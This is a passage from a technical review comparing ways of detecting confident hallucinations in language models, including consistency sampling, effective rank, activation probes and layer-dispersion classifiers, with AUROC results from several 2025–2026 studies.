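*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) gives the shares for three models on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. An answer counted as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. The last two columns below, calculated from those shares, show the ceiling from the formula and the AUROC of a detector that only checks whether all the samples agree.

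| Model | Errors that are confident | Correct answers that are confident | Highest possible AUROC | AUROC from agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 91% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 85% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Llama makes few confident errors, so flagging disagreement could catch a large share of its errors. But half of its correct answers also vary, so agreement is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. For Qwen, flagging every answer with any disagreement would catch only 38% of the errors.

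The ceiling assumes that agreeing answers all have the same score. The FinQA answers include worked reasoning, so their wording can differ even when the final number doesn't, and their effective rank would usually be above 1. A detector could exceed the ceiling only if this variation were greater for wrong answers than for right ones.

The ceiling may also fall as models get larger. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. For example, if inconsistent errors fall from 30 to 10 per 100 questions and consistent ones stay at 10, consistent errors rise from 25% to 50% of all errors. If correct answers show no variation, the ceiling drops from 0.875 to 0.75, even though the model makes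 fewer errors.

### Results on consistent errors

Tan and colleagues compared detectors separately on consistent and inconsistent errors, using equal numbers of each. They called an error consistent only if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. The formula gives values below 0.5 when every error is confident and some correct answers vary.

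Probes trained on hidden activations detected the consistent errors much better than measures of spread across samples did, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, though the probes scored higher on the inconsistent errors, at 0.86 to 0.96. The activations therefore contain information about confident errors that measures of spread across samples do not capture.

A second model can help detect consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through another model, trained a probe on that model's activations and combined its score with the score from the original model's probe. This raised the AUROCs on consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

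*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* tested effective rank itself. Across two Llama models and three sets of factual questions, its AUROC averaged 0.70 on all answers and 0.65 on questions where five samples largely agreed. AUROC fell in five of the six combinations of model and question set but rose from 0.69 to 0.76 for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions. The selection required high consistency but not identical wording, so effective rank could still measure some variation among the samples.

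The same experiment tested a detector based on sensitivity. It adds random noise to the vectors that represent the question and measures how the gradient for the model's answer changes. If $g$ is the gradient without noise and $g'$ the gradient with it, the score is

$$\|g\|\,\bigl(1-\cos(g,g')\bigr).$$

This score is based on the idea that a well-supported fact should survive small disturbances better than a memorised mistake. It averaged 0.73 on the consistent answers, needed no labelled training examples and beat effective rank in all six cases. But it requires gradients, which take more computation than reading activations, and it may flag rare facts that the model has memorised correctly.

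### Separating confused errors from stubborn ones

*The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GHOST, a detector for both kinds of error. It mainly targets confused hallucinations, in which the model's internal processing is unstable. It also targets stubborn ones, in which the researchers expect the vector to settle too early as it passes through the layers. GHOST uses a non-linear classifier trained on measures of how the vector changes across layers, together with the output probabilities.

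This kind of classifier can detect errors at both ends of a scale, which a single threshold can't. Suppose a measure of change between layers is 1 for stubborn errors, 2 for correct answers and 3 for confused errors, and the two kinds of error are equally common. Treating high values as a warning gives an AUROC of 0.5, although flagging everything except 2 would perfectly separate errors from correct answers.

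On four benchmarks covering finance, retrieved documents and general knowledge, GHOST beat other detectors that use internal activations. It was competitive with methods that use only the model's outputs, with less than a tenth of the computation. These overall results don't show that early settling identifies stubborn errors, because the gain could come entirely from detecting confused errors, and easy correct answers might also settle early.

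Two studies of GPT-2 Small tried to tell kinds of failure apart more directly. In *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026), the model continued three types of prompt:

- Prompts with almost no context, such as "The", which should make the text drift
- Ambiguous prompts, such as "The bank announced record levels of", which should make the model commit to one meaning, possibly the wrong one
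- Prompts that combine unfamiliar ideas, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene"

Korun used 15 prompts of each type and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds. For each generated token, Korun measured the length of its last-layer vector and how well that vector matched clusters found in ordinary text. No measure reliably separated drift from commitment, and none showed a significant difference in more than three of the 20 runs. The unfamiliar prompts produced the shortest vectors in 19 runs, but the difference from drift was significant in only four.

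The follow-up, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026), doubled the number of prompts and whitened the vectors, so that directions with little variance counted as much as the dominant ones. It then measured each vector's highest cosine similarity to any cluster centre, which should be greatest when the model has committed to a meaning. This similarity averaged 0.180 for the ambiguous prompts, 0.172 for drift and 0.168 for the unfamiliar ones, in the predicted order. The difference between commitment and drift had the predicted sign in 17 of 20 runs but was significant in only seven, and in three after correction for multiple comparisons.

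An entropy measure based on how evenly a vector matched the different clusters did worse. It distinguished the three types in 90% of runs with 15 prompts per type, but in only 5% with 30. All 20 runs used the same prompts, so the repeats showed only that the result was stable for those prompts. A detector tested with many seeds on a few questions could fail in the same way.

These experiments also provide little evidence about confident false answers. A model that continues the "bank" prompt with a sentence about money has made no mistake. Korun compared types of prompt but didn't check which continuations were false. Korun suggests that larger models might separate drift from commitment more clearly, but neither study tested a model larger than GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters.

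### What a linear probe reads

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. Its output therefore depends on where the vector lies, while effective rank measures how a group of vectors spreads out.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that position carries most of the information. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three datasets that supply both true and hallucinated responses. The models read these responses, and the researchers kept the last token's vector from each. They then calculated the mean shift

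$$\delta = \mu_{\text{false}} - \mu_{\text{true}},$$

the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. These are the average AUROCs across the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| Linear classifier that also adjusts for unequal variance | 0.920 |
| Linear probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
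| Linear probe after removing the mean shift | 0.499 |

Position along $\delta$ doesn't account for the variance along each axis. If the groups differ by 1 along two axes with variances of 100 and 1, a good classifier should rely mostly on the second axis. Adjusting for variance, as in the second row, closed about 73% of the gap between the first and third rows.

Lee and colleagues also built twelve detectors more complicated than the simple probe, including some that track how vectors change between layers. The eleven that could be tested within a single dataset scored between 0.68 and 0.89, and the simple probe scored higher than all of them. The detectors were built to test particular ideas and were not full versions of the best published systems.

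The drop to 0.499 is less informative than it looks, because removing the mean shift gives the two groups the same average. The best logistic regression, the type of linear probe used here, then gives every coordinate a weight of zero, however much the groups differ in other ways. For example, suppose true answers have the values −1 and 1 and false answers have −3 and 3. Both groups average zero, so the probe does no better than chance, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly.

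A better test is to train a non-linear classifier on the complete vectors and compare it with the linear probe. Lee and colleagues did this with a small neural network, and its AUROC was within 0.002 of the probe's in all nine cases. This is good evidence that a single last-token vector held little extra non-linear information in these cases. It doesn't rule out a signal in the spread between a text's tokens or between sampled answers, because the network received only one vector per text.

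Lee and colleagues also found that the 20 largest eigenvalues of the true and false groups had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, and concluded that the groups don't differ in covariance. A high correlation can't establish this. For example, the spectra 100, 10, 5, 5 and 100, 30, 15, 15 have a correlation of 0.99 but effective ranks of 1.87 and 2.86.

### Why the spectrum misses a mean shift

The flattened cloud used earlier has the points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Adding 10 to every first coordinate gives a second cloud with the points (13, 0), (7, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). A probe that flags first coordinates above 5 separates the two clouds perfectly. But centring subtracts (10, 0) from the second cloud and makes the two identical, so every measure based on the centred spectrum gives both the same value.

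Skipping the centring step doesn't reliably solve this. An uncentred spectrum changes with the length of the average vector, but it can't distinguish a shift from its opposite. If one cloud moves by +5 along the first axis and the other by −5, their singular values are equal because the clouds are mirror images. A probe could still separate them by the sign of the first coordinate.

The same applies to the vectors of a single answer. If the token vectors of a false answer all shift by the same amount, their centred effective rank stays the same. Spectral measures can therefore give weak results even when the activations contain information about truth, in the form of a mean shift between true and false texts.

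### Labels and transfer to new data

The probe's advantage comes from labelled examples, and it may work well only on the data it was trained on. Lee and colleagues found that the mean shifts of two halves of TruthfulQA had a cosine similarity of about 0.85, while those of different datasets averaged 0.12. With Mistral-7B, 500 labelled examples from a new dataset brought the AUROC to an average of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained and tested on the same dataset.

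Testing a probe on answers the model writes itself also changes the data. When Lee and colleagues took the mean shift computed from supplied TruthfulQA responses and applied it to responses generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.477. The shifts for supplied and generated responses were almost perpendicular, so the figure of 0.952 is weak evidence of how the same probe would perform in ordinary use.

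*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports a similar pattern on benchmarks whose false texts came from language models. Detection scored 0.76 to 0.99 within a domain and 0.50 across domains. This may be because each benchmark's false answers have their own style. Length alone scored at most 0.61 on the three datasets in the mean-shift study, so it can't explain the probe's result, but other features of wording might.

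In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura compare detectors given only the answer, the answer and its question, or both of these and the source document. This is a useful check for answers based on a source, because a detector that performs equally well without the source can't be succeeding by comparing the answer with it.

Probes trained on generated answers have transferred somewhat better. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on science questions and tested it on general knowledge, or the other way round, it still scored 0.69 to 0.79 on consistent errors. In *Confidently Wrong*, moving probes between two sets of financial questions lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

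That study also shows why 0.5 can be too low a baseline for a probe. Among FinQA answers on which all eight samples agreed, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best measure based on output probabilities or the model's own assessment. But in a pilot on all answers, a probe on a version of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached about 0.63. Random weights contain no learned facts, so the probe must have used surface features of the text.

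Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, tested probes on longer answers from models with up to 405 billion parameters. A probe applied to a single answer performed comparably to methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation. It also worked on text from models that weren't used in its training, using the activations of a smaller open model that processed the text. Working on text from new models doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on new subjects.

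### Adding labels to measures of spread

Researchers can also train a classifier on spread itself. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called SIVR. For each token, it takes the hidden activations from every layer and computes the log-determinant of their covariance, along with the circular variance

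$$1 - \left\|\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\hat h_\ell\right\| ,$$

where $\hat h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ scaled to length one. If all the vectors point the same way, the circular variance is 0. For two perpendicular vectors it is 0.29. SIVR adds the entropy of the next-token probabilities and passes the sequence of values to a small classifier trained on labelled answers.

Keeping the sequence lets the classifier react to a change at one word. For example, in the false statement that Praia is a city in Portugal, the log-determinant rose sharply at "Portugal". Averaging over the whole answer would hide much of that rise.

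These are the average AUROCs over seven question sets:

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SIVR | 0.740 | 0.791 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.707 | 0.731 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.671 | 0.686 |
| Next-token entropy | 0.645 | 0.658 |

SIVR's lead over SAPLMA suggests that measures of spread between layers can be useful when a classifier is trained on them. But it doesn't clearly show that SIVR beats simple probes, because in the mean-shift study SAPLMA, a small neural network, scored 0.919, while a linear probe with a strong penalty on large weights scored 0.952. SIVR also takes the output entropy as an input, so its overall score doesn't isolate the contribution of spread.

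Srey and colleagues report that SIVR transfers better to new tasks than competing methods and doesn't need a large training set. This is plausible, because a detector trained on a few measures per token is less able to memorise a dataset's style than one trained on thousands of coordinates. But SIVR needs labelled answers, so it lacks the main practical advantage of effective rank.

### The case for keeping spectral measures

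Effective rank needs no labelled answers to calculate, and only a few to set an alarm threshold. This is most useful for new subjects, where labels are scarce. According to Shamsi (2026), sampling methods avoid labels but stop improving, while supervised probes score higher on familiar data but deteriorate sharply with few labels. For monitoring damage during training, however, held-out loss also needs no labels and gave a faster alarm in the tests described earlier.

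Spectral measures may also help identify the kind of failure. High effective rank across sampled answers suggests that the model is choosing between alternatives, in which case looking up the fact might help. A probe's score alone doesn't distinguish this from a confident error. Effective rank could therefore pick out the answers that vary, and a probe could check the consistent ones. The FinQA results give some support for this division, since the probe's advantage over output-based measures was larger for confident answers than for unsure ones.

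Direct comparisons on the same answers are still limited. The table shows AUROCs from the studies above.

| Study and data | Measure of spread | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, supplied responses | EigenScore 0.565, Hidden Score 0.500 | 0.952 |
| Tan and colleagues, inconsistent errors | Semantic entropy 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Tan and colleagues, consistent errors | Semantic entropy 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
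| Srey and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Semantic entropy 0.686 | 0.731 |
| *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, consistent answers | Effective rank 0.65 | Not tested |

The first row has the largest gap and is the least reliable. The Hidden Score was exactly 0.500 on all three datasets, which is what a detector gets when it assigns every text the same score. Lee and colleagues evaluated all methods on stored last-token vectors, but the Hidden Score needs a vector for every token and EigenScore needs several sampled answers. They may therefore have tested both measures without the data those measures were designed for.

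None of these studies compares effective rank with a linear probe on the same generated answers, and some shared collections of activations don't allow that comparison. *PARALLAX* stores the average of a response's token vectors at each of four layers, which suits a probe but discards the spread between tokens. A fair comparison would need the separate token vectors, several sampled answers to each question, and separate results for consistent and inconsistent errors.
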